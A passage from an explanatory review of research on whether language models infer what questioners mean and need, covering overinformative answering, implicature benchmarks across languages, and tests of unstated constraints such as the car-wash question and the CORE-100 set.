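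The first term is higher when the response describes the world more fully, and the second is higher when it helps more with the likely decision problem. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Like the speaker S₁, the answerer usually gives the response with the highest score but sometimes gives a lower-scoring one.

In PRIOR-PQ, the questioner asks the question that will help her most. Taylor's librarians would have objected, because their readers cut a question down to what they thought the library could supply. If officials deciding on a tax shorten their questions in the same way, the chance of the short question under D1 might be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Even with equal priors, the posterior for D1 would then be 0.4, and the fuller list would win by 0.78 to 0.68.

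### "Do you have iced tea?"

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, tested whether people decide what extra information to give based on how useful it is. For their first experiment, they recruited 162 people online and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each participant read four short scenes and typed a reply to a question in each. In one scene, the participant is tending a bar that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" is a complete answer. Iced coffee is probably the best substitute, soda is a worse one though also a soft drink, and Chardonnay is no help.

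People most often offered the best substitute alone. The researchers' regression implies that people did this nearly three times as often as they mentioned the other similar option, and about five times as often as they listed everything. They hardly ever offered the unrelated option alone.

Iced coffee is also the drink most like iced tea, so participants might have matched the words without thinking about the customer. The second experiment, with 130 people recruited and 11 excluded, separated similarity from usefulness by placing the same question and options in two situations. In one pair, someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?", and the participant has bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. In one situation the person asking has friends sleeping over, and in the other they need to pack a large mirror. The sleeping bag is the best substitute when friends are staying and the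 bubble wrap is the best for packing the mirror, while the pillow is the item most like a blanket. Across 12 such pairs, people changed what they offered to suit the situation.

The researchers gave the same scenes to several language models and tested OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci-003) most thoroughly. They prompted it with either no example or one worked example, which contained an explanation of what would suit the questioner, a sample answer, or both. The table shows the percentage of each type of reply in the second experiment.

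| What the reply offered | People | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, explanation only | GPT-3, answer only | GPT-3, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best substitute for the situation | 33 | 6 | 28 | 54 | 45 |
| The item most like the one requested | 10 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| The other situation's substitute, or a mix of related items | 33 | 31 | 21 | 15 | 22 |
| An unrelated item | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
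| Everything available | 3 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 9 |
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Without an example answer, GPT-3 listed everything in 42% of replies, compared with 3% for people. An explanation alone barely changed that rate, but an example answer eliminated such replies and made GPT-3 choose the best substitute more often than people did.

This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3 could infer the purpose once it had seen the format. The researchers shuffled the options for people, but always listed the best substitute first for the models, to give them every advantage. A model that had learned from the example to name one item could have scored well by naming the first one listed.

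The long lists also have more than one possible explanation. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that people had to type their replies and could not copy from the text, while GPT-3 could add items without extra effort. In PRIOR-PQ's terms, GPT-3 may have differed from people in k, the weight on length, as well as in how well it judged what the questioner needed.

These results come from GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on the models of 2026. The nearest later result is for GPT-4o mini. In *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins asked it to rate how satisfying each option would be to someone who wanted something else. Its average ratings closely tracked people's, with R² (the share of variation accounted for) at 0.92 for the first set of scenes and 0.87 for the second. The ratings thus reflected,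 for example, that iced coffee is a better substitute for iced tea than Chardonnay is. The researchers did not test whether the model's answers to a customer would reflect this too.

### Does the formula fit the answers?

To run PRIOR-PQ on the iced-tea scenes, the researchers gave it four or five decision problems, one for each thing the customer might want, and took the values from ratings by other participants. A simplified version in Linglib shows the arithmetic. The question makes the customer five times as likely to want iced tea as any one of the other drinks. On a ten-point scale, mentioning iced coffee is then worth 5.6, mentioning soda 4.2, saying only "no" 3.4 and naming all three drinks 7.1. The model subtracts about a point for each drink mentioned, which gives iced coffee the highest score at 4.6, followed by the full list at 4.1, the bare "no" at 3.4 and soda at 3.2.

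The simplified version ranks the full list second, higher than people do. The complete model ranks the replies in the same order as people, predicting the best substitute in 62% of replies, a bare "no" in 22%, the similar drink in 14% and the full list in less than 1%. PRIOR-PQ also reproduced the order of results in a small rerun of Clark's credit-card questions with 25 participants, predicting a full list of cards in 12%, 66% and 75% of replies to three different questions.

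The fit is less impressive because the researchers adjusted the weights separately for each experiment. In the first iced-tea experiment, the best value of β was 0.96, meaning the answerer put almost all the weight on helping with the decision. In the second it was 0.29, so describing the world counted for more, even though that experiment was designed to bring out the questioner's purpose. The formula can describe what people did in both experiments, but predicting what they would do in a new one would require knowing the weights in advance.

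### Learning from actions as well as words

A questioner's actions can also reveal what she wants. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combines plan recognition with Bayes' rule. The program assumes that a person has a goal g and a joint plan p for reaching it with an assistant's help. It observes the person's actions a and words u, and infers the goal and plan together. Leaving out the terms for how the surroundings change and when the person speaks, the calculation is:

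P(g, p | a, u) ∝ P(g, p) · P(a | p) · P(u | p)

A language model supplies the last factor by scoring how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words. The assistant then takes the action that would burden the person least, on average, across the plans that are still possible.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems. In one puzzle the player asks for "a red key" when three are available, and the program works out from the player's movements which one would be useful. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two, and the program fetches both.

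On average, CLIPS gave the player's true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human raters. It gave 0.55 when it used only the player's words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, gave 0.29, but it is several generations old, had one attempt at each puzzle and saw only the final frame. It may have failed at the spatial reasoning more than at understanding the request. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is more informative because it shows how much worse the program does when it ignores the player's actions.

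CLIPS also leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence it uses to infer the player's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that has stood still so far might conclude that the player's goal needs no help. An adviser could make a similar mistake by treating a bare list it has already sent as a sign that the official only wanted a list.

### Who supplies the numbers?

All these models work on problems where somebody has already listed the possibilities. CLIPS checks every goal and plan in turn, which its creators say becomes impossible when there are too many. In the iced-tea model, the customer can want only one of the drinks the researchers wrote into the scene, whereas the official could have dozens of purposes.

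Leaving a purpose off the list is worse than giving it too low a probability. Bayes' rule multiplies a purpose's prior by the chance of the question given that purpose, so a purpose with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the official says. An adviser who considers only D1 and D2 will become increasingly confident in one of them, even if the official is preparing to argue against a tax.

Setting the priors is a separate difficulty. CLIPS treats every goal as equally likely at the start, which is reasonable for four gems in a puzzle. For an official, equal priors would ignore most of what a colleague knows about her. A language model whose prompt doesn't mention her job or the review has to assume she is something like the average person who asks about taxes on sugary drinks, who may well be a student writing an essay.

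*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes three main ways to supply the alternatives and judgements these models need. Researchers can write them by hand, collect them from people in extra experiments, or get them from a language model. In the paper's own framework, SAGE, one language-model component proposes alternatives, such as other things the speaker might have said or meant. Another evaluates them, and fixed rules then select the result.

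SAGE was tested on describing an object so that a listener can pick it out, on interpreting unusual phrasing, and on conversational implicatures. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. They were less dependable as evaluators, giving good intuitive judgements but doing worse when asked for the measures that a linguistic theory defines.

None of the tests involved advice, but this division of labour looks promising for advice too. A language model could list the reasons a budget official might have for asking about sugary drinks, including some that a researcher would miss, and estimate how useful each possible answer would be. The rules would then do the arithmetic, and anyone could inspect the numbers and change any that looked wrong. The estimates would need checking against real officials, because the arithmetic can't correct a bad prior.

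Such a system would also need to be able to ask clarifying questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the things that CLIPS cannot yet do, although in principle the same calculations could show when a question is worth the delay.

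## Do models recognise what a question implies?

A simple way to test whether a language model can infer what a speaker means is to describe a scene, quote a remark from it and ask the model what the remark means. Most of these tests have the model choose from a few possible meanings, so they measure whether it recognises the right one, not whether it would give a useful reply. Recent models beat native speakers on some tests and do worse than a coin toss on others, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers ask the question.

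### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models with 374 people on the same multiple-choice questions. In one, a man is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks, "Are you going out?" The options are that she wants him to take the rubbish out, tell her his plans, bring his friends over or spend more time with the family. Besides the intended meaning, each question offers a literal reading, here that she wants to know his plans, and others that only share words or associations with the story.

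The smallest models, including GPT-2, did no better than chance. The largest came close to people on some tasks, and when they were wrong, they mostly took the remark literally. They were weakest on jokes, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for example, chose the right punchline for a joke only 55% of the time. Both people and models did much worse on irony without the story, because "Oh, it is so pleasant here" could be sincere. Their scores fell less on indirect requests, some of which are conventional enough to understand without context.

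*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) reused nearly all of these items in November 2026. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97% across the seven tasks and got every joke right, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 88%. The English items have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. But Gemini also averaged 95% on Chinese versions adapted for the new test. Short, carefully written items like these no longer show much difference between the best models and people.

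### One question in many scenes

Each remark in those items appears in only one story, so a model may be able to guess the answer from the remark's wording. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) removes this shortcut by keeping a question fixed and changing the scene around it. When a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he means that she should stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she implies that she hasn't done hers.

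They built the test in five steps.

1. They picked 30 everyday questions by hand and used GPT-4o to expand them to 300. Each has a default meaning, which is how people would take it without any context.
2. They listed other purposes that the question might serve, such as scolding, offering or apologising, and favoured those furthest from the default meaning.
3. For each purpose, GPT-4o wrote three scenes, along with the comment the speaker would be implying. It could decline if nobody would plausibly use the question that way.
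4. Each scene became an item with five options: the comment GPT-4o had intended, the question's default meaning, and three comments from other scenes with the same question.
5. Annotators recruited online, 62 in all, answered the items. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four out of five annotators chose the same option, and counted that option as correct even if GPT-4o had intended another. This left 819 items.

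In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The guest could be advising the host to put on a jacket, complaining of cruelty, asking for the window to be closed, offering to turn on the heater, or just wondering whether the host is cold. A request to close the window fits best because the guest is timid and the window is open.

Arai and Ren then selected 400 hard items and gave them to twelve models from 2024 and 2025, which are several releases older than the models available in December 2026. Random guessing would score 20%.

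| | Correct (%) | Correct when asked to explain first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | – |
| OpenAI o3 | 67 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45 | 43 |

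The 21-point gap between people and the best model exaggerates how far models lag on ordinary questions. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and annotators had disagreed about them, or because annotators had rejected the meaning GPT-4o intended. People chose that meaning in only 27% of the hard items, compared with 94% of the rest. Also, if the human score of 88% comes from the same annotators, it could not have fallen below 80%, because at least four out of five of them had to agree on every item.

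Arai and Ren give conflicting figures for GPT-4o on the hard items. In their introduction, they call it the best model, with a score of 76%, compared with 89% for people. In their results table, it scores 62%, behind o3 and both Claude models, and their discussion matches the table. The 76% may come from an earlier version of the test.

### Reading too much into a scene

Arai and Ren describe two kinds of mistake that models made and people mostly didn't. One is reading hostile intent into a question. In one example, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older one confidently asks whether to carry some of them. People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

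The other mistake is to give one detail far too much weight. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request to turn it down. A model fixed on the word "sheepish" and decided that the parent was apologising for not having considered the child's love of music. An adviser would make a similar mistake by inferring what the official wants mainly from the fact that she is writing from a train.

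In both mistakes, the model reads too much into the question, whereas Hu and colleagues found that models mostly erred by being too literal. The answer options partly explain the difference, because only one of the five in each DRInQ item is the question's default meaning. A model that gets an item wrong will therefore usually have chosen some other implied meaning. Arai and Ren also illustrate the two mistakes without counting them, so their work doesn't show which is more common.

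Three instructions were tested as ways to correct these mistakes. The first was not to infer malice without support from the context, the second was to ignore details with no clear bearing on the act of asking, and the third was to consider the question alone, then the context, and only then choose. All three helped the smaller models, the third most. GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to 73% on the full set, and GPT-5 Mini rose from 71% to 81%, close to GPT-4o's 82%. The larger models' scores hardly changed. The small models could evidently interpret many scenes that they got wrong without the instructions, but something other than a lack of guidance limited the large ones.

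These scores don't fit those in the table. GPT-5 Nano did worse on the full set (41%) than on the hard items alone (45%), and GPT-4o would have needed to get nearly every easier item right to reach 82% overall. The two experiments probably used different prompts, so comparing scores only within each experiment is safer.

### Scripted and unscripted conversation

Requests for advice don't usually come in two-sentence scenes. To get closer to real conversation, Cao and colleagues took dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names. For each language, they wrote 20 questions on each of three subjects: jokes, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Ten native speakers of each language answered the questions too. The table shows the percentage of questions that these speakers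 and four of the eight models answered correctly.

| | English jokes | English irony | English maxims | Chinese jokes | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 85 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

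Cao and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse here than on the short written items, and that most did worse than people. But Gemini did better than the native speakers in five of six columns, with its reasoning switched off or minimised. Its lead on jokes could come partly from memory, because the correct option is the original punchline and scripts of the show are online. Memory would help less with irony and maxims, for which the researchers wrote the options. Twenty questions and ten people are too few to establish that Gemini is better than people, but the results don't suggest that it is worse.

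Models do much worse with unscripted conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and a range of open-weight models on 271 items, 50 of them from recorded telephone conversations. In one of these conversations, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which implies that the family plays there. The models had to say whether each implied meaning was true or false. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 accepted 81% of the implied meanings in invented exchanges and 44% in the telephone conversations. People accepted 91% and 78%, respectively.

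That 44% is hard to interpret because the right answer was always "true", so the test rewarded models that tend to agree. The very small Qwen3-4B matched people on the telephone items, at 78%, while the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 48%. People also had an easier task. They rated how likely each meaning was on a seven-point scale, and someone could think it fairly likely that the family plays golf but still hesitate to call it true. They were counted as recognising a meaning if they rated it above their own average. Half the items they rated contained a later remark that took the implication back, which lowered that average.

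The same experiment tested whether models notice when a speaker withdraws an implicature, as Grice said speakers can. For example, the golf speaker adds that the house is taking up time. GPT-5.4 accepted the implied meaning and then became less sure of it in 34% of the telephone items, compared with 72% for people. Most of this gap arose because GPT-5.4 accepted fewer of the implied meanings in the first place. It revised about 77% of those it accepted, compared with about 92% for people. An adviser needs to be able to revise an earlier inference in this way when the official remarks, halfway through a conversation, that her minister has more or less made up his mind.

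### Other languages

Cao and colleagues found that, averaged over all their tasks, models developed mainly in English scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while those developed mainly in Chinese scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. The three Llama models, the newest of which dates from 2024, accounted for almost all of the first group's drop in Chinese. Gemini scored 93% in both languages. The difference between these two languages may be disappearing for the strongest models, though both languages have vast amounts of text to learn from.

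*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 578 items written in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, many of which depend on local conventions. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try" is politely declining, but models predicted that she would come. A Tamil host who asks departing guests what the rush is wants them to stay, but models took it as a question about an emergency.

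When models erred on multiple-choice items that had a clearly literal wrong option, they chose that option 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. Models also got more items right in each language's own script (77%) than in the Latin letters that many people use for typing messages (71%). The five models ranged from Llama-3-8B to Gemma-4-31B, which did best, and included none of the leading commercial systems.

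### How the way of asking changes the score

Singh and colleagues also tested the same kinds of implied meaning without offering interpretations to choose from. They showed a model a remark and a second statement, and asked whether the remark entailed the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Every model scored lower on this test than on multiple choice in every language. Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 86% to 43%.

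Some of that fall may come from ambiguous labels. For example, a teacher tells a pupil, Rahul, that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam. If the second statement is that Rahul won a real fort, someone who understood the compliment might answer "neither" instead of "contradicts". But this can't explain most of the errors, because when the correct label was "contradicts", models took the literal reading and answered "entails" 54% of the time.

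Translation is the closest of their tasks to free text, because the model has to put the meaning into its own words. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, chose the right interpretation for 67% to 89% of the Malayalam items, depending on the type, but produced the worst translations of the five models. It may simply translate Malayalam badly, but either way, its good multiple-choice score didn't guarantee that it could express the meaning.

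Researchers must also choose whether to use a model's stated answer or the probabilities it assigns to different sentences. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared the two methods on words that form a scale. For example, "some" suggests "not all", and "good" suggests "not excellent". People draw such inferences more readily for some pairs than others, and "warm", for instance, only weakly suggests "not hot". The two methods' results usually had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.25, and sometimes a negative one. Qwen2 models seldom preferred the implied meaning when measured by probability, but nearly always did when asked to choose between two sentences.

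Neither result clearly shows what those models understood. "The movie is not excellent" is one word longer than "The movie is excellent", which tends to make it less probable whatever the model infers from "good". In the choice between two sentences, Cho describes the implied meaning as option 1 throughout, so a model that always answered "1" would have scored 100%. Several Qwen2 models did choose it for almost every pair of words, including those where people often don't. All the models in this study were small and several generations old, so it is more useful for assessing the methods than for assessing current systems.

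Telling models to reason before answering has mixed effects. In Cao and colleagues' tests, asking models to think about the speaker's state of mind raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 67% to 71% in English and from 54% to 61% in Chinese, but slightly lowered Gemini's scores. This prompt also reduced the share of errors that were literal answers, though some models then chose a different wrong meaning. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the share of literal errors.

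Small differences in method can make progress look like decline. *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a workshop abstract, concludes that GPT-3.5 was better at pragmatics than its successors. Its main evidence is how much less often models answered "false" when judging what a statement literally means rather than what it implies. The share of "false" answers fell by about 7 percentage points for people, 3 for GPT-3.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o, 1 for Claude Opus 4 and 0 for GPT-4.1.

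Differences of a point or two are weak evidence, particularly when we don't know the number of items. In the second experiment, which made the stronger word relevant to the conversation, the share of "false" answers rose by 24.6 points for GPT-4.1 and about 3 for GPT-3.5. The researchers report no significant effect for GPT-4o in this experiment but later call its "success" there superficial, perhaps because they confused it with GPT-4.1. Gemini's near-perfect scores on items that text-davinci-002 failed are better evidence about the trend, even if Gemini had memorised some of them.

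### Whose reading counts as correct?

In most of these tests, the correct answer is what annotators or the test's writers think an invented speaker meant. The game Wavelength avoids this problem because the speaker has a definite meaning in mind. One player sees a number on a scale, such as hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a clue, and the other player guesses the number. For the clue "early winter" the number was 70, and people guessed 76 on average. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that large models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessed nearly as accurately as people, but the models' guesses for a given clue varied less than people's. An adviser with the same tendency might settle too early on one purpose for the official's question, which has several plausible purposes.

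In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven adults had 200 conversations with language models on subjects such as money and friends, and recorded after each turn what they had wanted from the reply. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict these judgements.

Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rankings from five models, including GPT-5.4, were slightly negatively correlated with the participants' own. On yes-or-no questions about what the participant would have liked the reply to do, Mistral Large scored highest, at 83%, and Opus 4.7 lowest, at 77%. A model that is relatively good at one of these tasks can therefore be relatively poor at the other.

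At each turn, participants compared three replies, including one they had written themselves and may have favoured for that reason. The sample was also small, with only eleven people. Still, these results suggest that predicting what a particular person wants is harder than choosing the meaning most readers would give to a remark.

### When models write the tests

Researchers increasingly use models to write or adapt test items, because people are slow at it. Arai and Ren paid people to write scenes, which took them about two minutes each. Readers then compared 192 of these scenes with scenes by GPT-4o. They inferred the intended comment more often from the human-written scenes, but found GPT-4o's more novel in 37% of comparisons and the human ones more novel in 22%.

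In one pair of examples, a human writer and GPT-4o each had to turn "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" into an insult. The human writer had a husband ask it after his wife's failed attempt at a nice meal. This could be an insult, but he might also be trying to console her. GPT-4o had an adult child ask it "mockingly" on seeing a parent's messy dining area, which leaves the reader little to infer. A test full of such labels is easier than real conversation in one respect, since an email from the official will not be labelled as anxious or impatient.

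Arai and Ren conclude that models can write plausible scenes with implied meanings but often fail to interpret them. Their figures for GPT-4o don't show this clearly. In an ordinary sample of its scenes, people chose the meaning GPT-4o had intended for 81% of the items. In the full validated set, which contains more disputed items, people chose the intended meaning for 67%, while GPT-4o's own answers matched people's for 82%. GPT-4o seems to have interpreted the scenes at least as well as it wrote them. However, it was tested on scenes it had written, whereas Cao and colleagues excluded every model that had helped to adapt their items.

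In an informal study posted on an online forum, models had more trouble writing implicit cues. The researcher wanted conversations where a user's messages gradually reveal that the assistant's instructions misdescribe the user. For instance, an assistant set up for young children might receive a question about changing pension providers. The models writing the conversations kept making users ask outright for different treatment, and the models judging the conversations rated these highly. Larger models did somewhat better, but the researcher completed few runs with them.

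Arai and Ren gave the models the question, the purpose and examples, and asked only for a short scene, which people then checked. The forum study asked models for a whole conversation in which the user never states the important fact, and used other models to check it. Anyone testing whether a model can advise an official would need conversations like those in the forum study, and would probably have to get people who know the official's work to write them, or at least to remove the sentences that give the answer away.

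## Do models notice constraints the user leaves unstated?

A model can understand exactly what a user means and still give advice that cannot work, because it overlooks a constraint the user didn't mention. The best-known example is a question that spread online in February 2026. As Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

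Most people would find it too obvious to mention that the car has to be at the car wash. The user was not hinting at this, as a speaker does with an implicature. A model can find the constraint only by considering what washing a car involves.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) describes a larger test by Opper, a company that provides access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten times. Five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 chose it sometimes, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which did so seven times. The other 33 never did.

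Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some right answers also relied on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

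Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. (Wunderlich writes that 48 did worse, but the scores in the post put the number at 46.)

### Is the question ambiguous?

If more than a quarter of people chose walking, the question may be at fault, because it leaves out where the car is. A listener who follows Grice in assuming that people ask sensible questions might reason that nobody would consider walking if they had to bring the car. The car must then already be at the car wash, which would make "walk" good advice.

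The explanations that Wunderlich quotes show little sign of this reasoning. Most compare walking with driving without saying where the car would be. The closest to an exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which told the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

Jo tested whether telling a model where the car is changes its advice. Without that information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 trials. When Jo added to its instructions that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in six of 20. At least for that model, ambiguity about the car's location can explain only some of the failures.

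It is unclear why people chose walking, since nobody asked them. Some may have pictured the car already at the car wash, and others may have pressed a button without thinking. A fairer comparison would use questions on which people agree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a set for *The Model Says Walk*. Their version of the car-wash question did not qualify, even after a rewrite, because it failed at least one of several checks, though not necessarily the one for agreement.

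### Asking with and without the constraint

Li and colleagues also object to the usual way of scoring these questions. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or merely because it tends to recommend driving. To tell which, researchers need a matching question without that constraint, such as one from someone who is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card and can therefore walk. If the model answers "drive" to that question too, its correct answer to the original is weak evidence that it took the car into account.

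Their paired tests therefore use two figures:

- p_A is how often the model chooses the option that respects the constraint when the constraint applies.
- p_R is how often it chooses that same option when an edit to the question has removed the constraint.

Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy converts it to the scale of an ordinary test score:

S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy = (p_A + (1 − p_R)) ÷ 2 = (1 + S) ÷ 2

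GPT-5.4, for example, respected the constraint in 92% of trials where it applied, but chose the same cautious option in 31% of trials where it didn't. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) ÷ 2 = 0.805. It would have scored 0.92 on a test that only included trials where the constraint applied. A model that always chose the cautious option would score a perfect 1 on that test, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5, the same as random guessing.

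The same design would suit advice. To test whether a model notices that the customs service can't collect a tax on sugary drinks until the following year, a researcher should also give it an otherwise identical case in which the service can already collect it.

### What happens as the distance grows

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. After each question they added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the answer. The sensible answer for coffee depends on the distance, but washing a car at the car wash requires driving it there, so a model that let this constraint decide would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

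In six of the seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the need to bring the car to the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The constraint had an effect, but at short range it was too weak to change the answer. Across all seven models, the correlation between the coffee and car wash curves of preference against distance was between 0.80 and 0.97. Questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar results.

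GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, favouring driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that the constraint didn't determine its answer either. They note that its preference for driving grew with distance, but this is weak evidence, because a model that fully accounted for the constraint might still favour driving more strongly at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres. Their better evidence is that the model barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer.

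The same model chose driving in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. The wording and distance differed, and Wunderlich asked for a reason, whereas the sweeps didn't let the models write anything before answering. The sweeps' results may therefore differ from what someone would see when using a model that reasons first.

### Which constraints models miss

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to cover more than errands by car. In 142 of the prompts, a cue such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method makes an option tempting, but an unstated constraint rules it out. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times and were right 84% of the time on these 142. On 19 scenarios, each written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

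HOB also includes rewrites without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these. But the rewrites changed too many other things. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough to count as differing in only one fact.

They therefore built a stricter set, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each scenario differ by a small edit. In one scenario, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry home easily on foot. Five trained raters judged each of 141 candidate scenarios. The set kept the 100 scenarios in which at least four raters agreed on the best action and the edit reversed that action. Ten models then chose between two options, seven times for each version.

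The table shows average results by type of constraint, with 14 models for HOB and ten for CORE-100.

| Type of constraint | Example | HOB: correct when it applies (%) | CORE-100: correct when it applies (%) | CORE-100: wrongly applied when absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 72.9 | 18.8 |
| Capability: the means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
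| Validity: a precondition does not hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| Scope: the business does not offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| Procedure: a step or time window is missing | The shop is closed | 81.7 | 99.7 | 28.0 |

The car-wash question thus belongs to the type that models find hardest. The average model in CORE-100 chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. With the other types, the same models rarely missed a real constraint but much more often applied one that was absent.

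### Applying constraints that are not there

Individual models differed greatly on CORE-100, especially on the 16 presence scenarios.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A on presence scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
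| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

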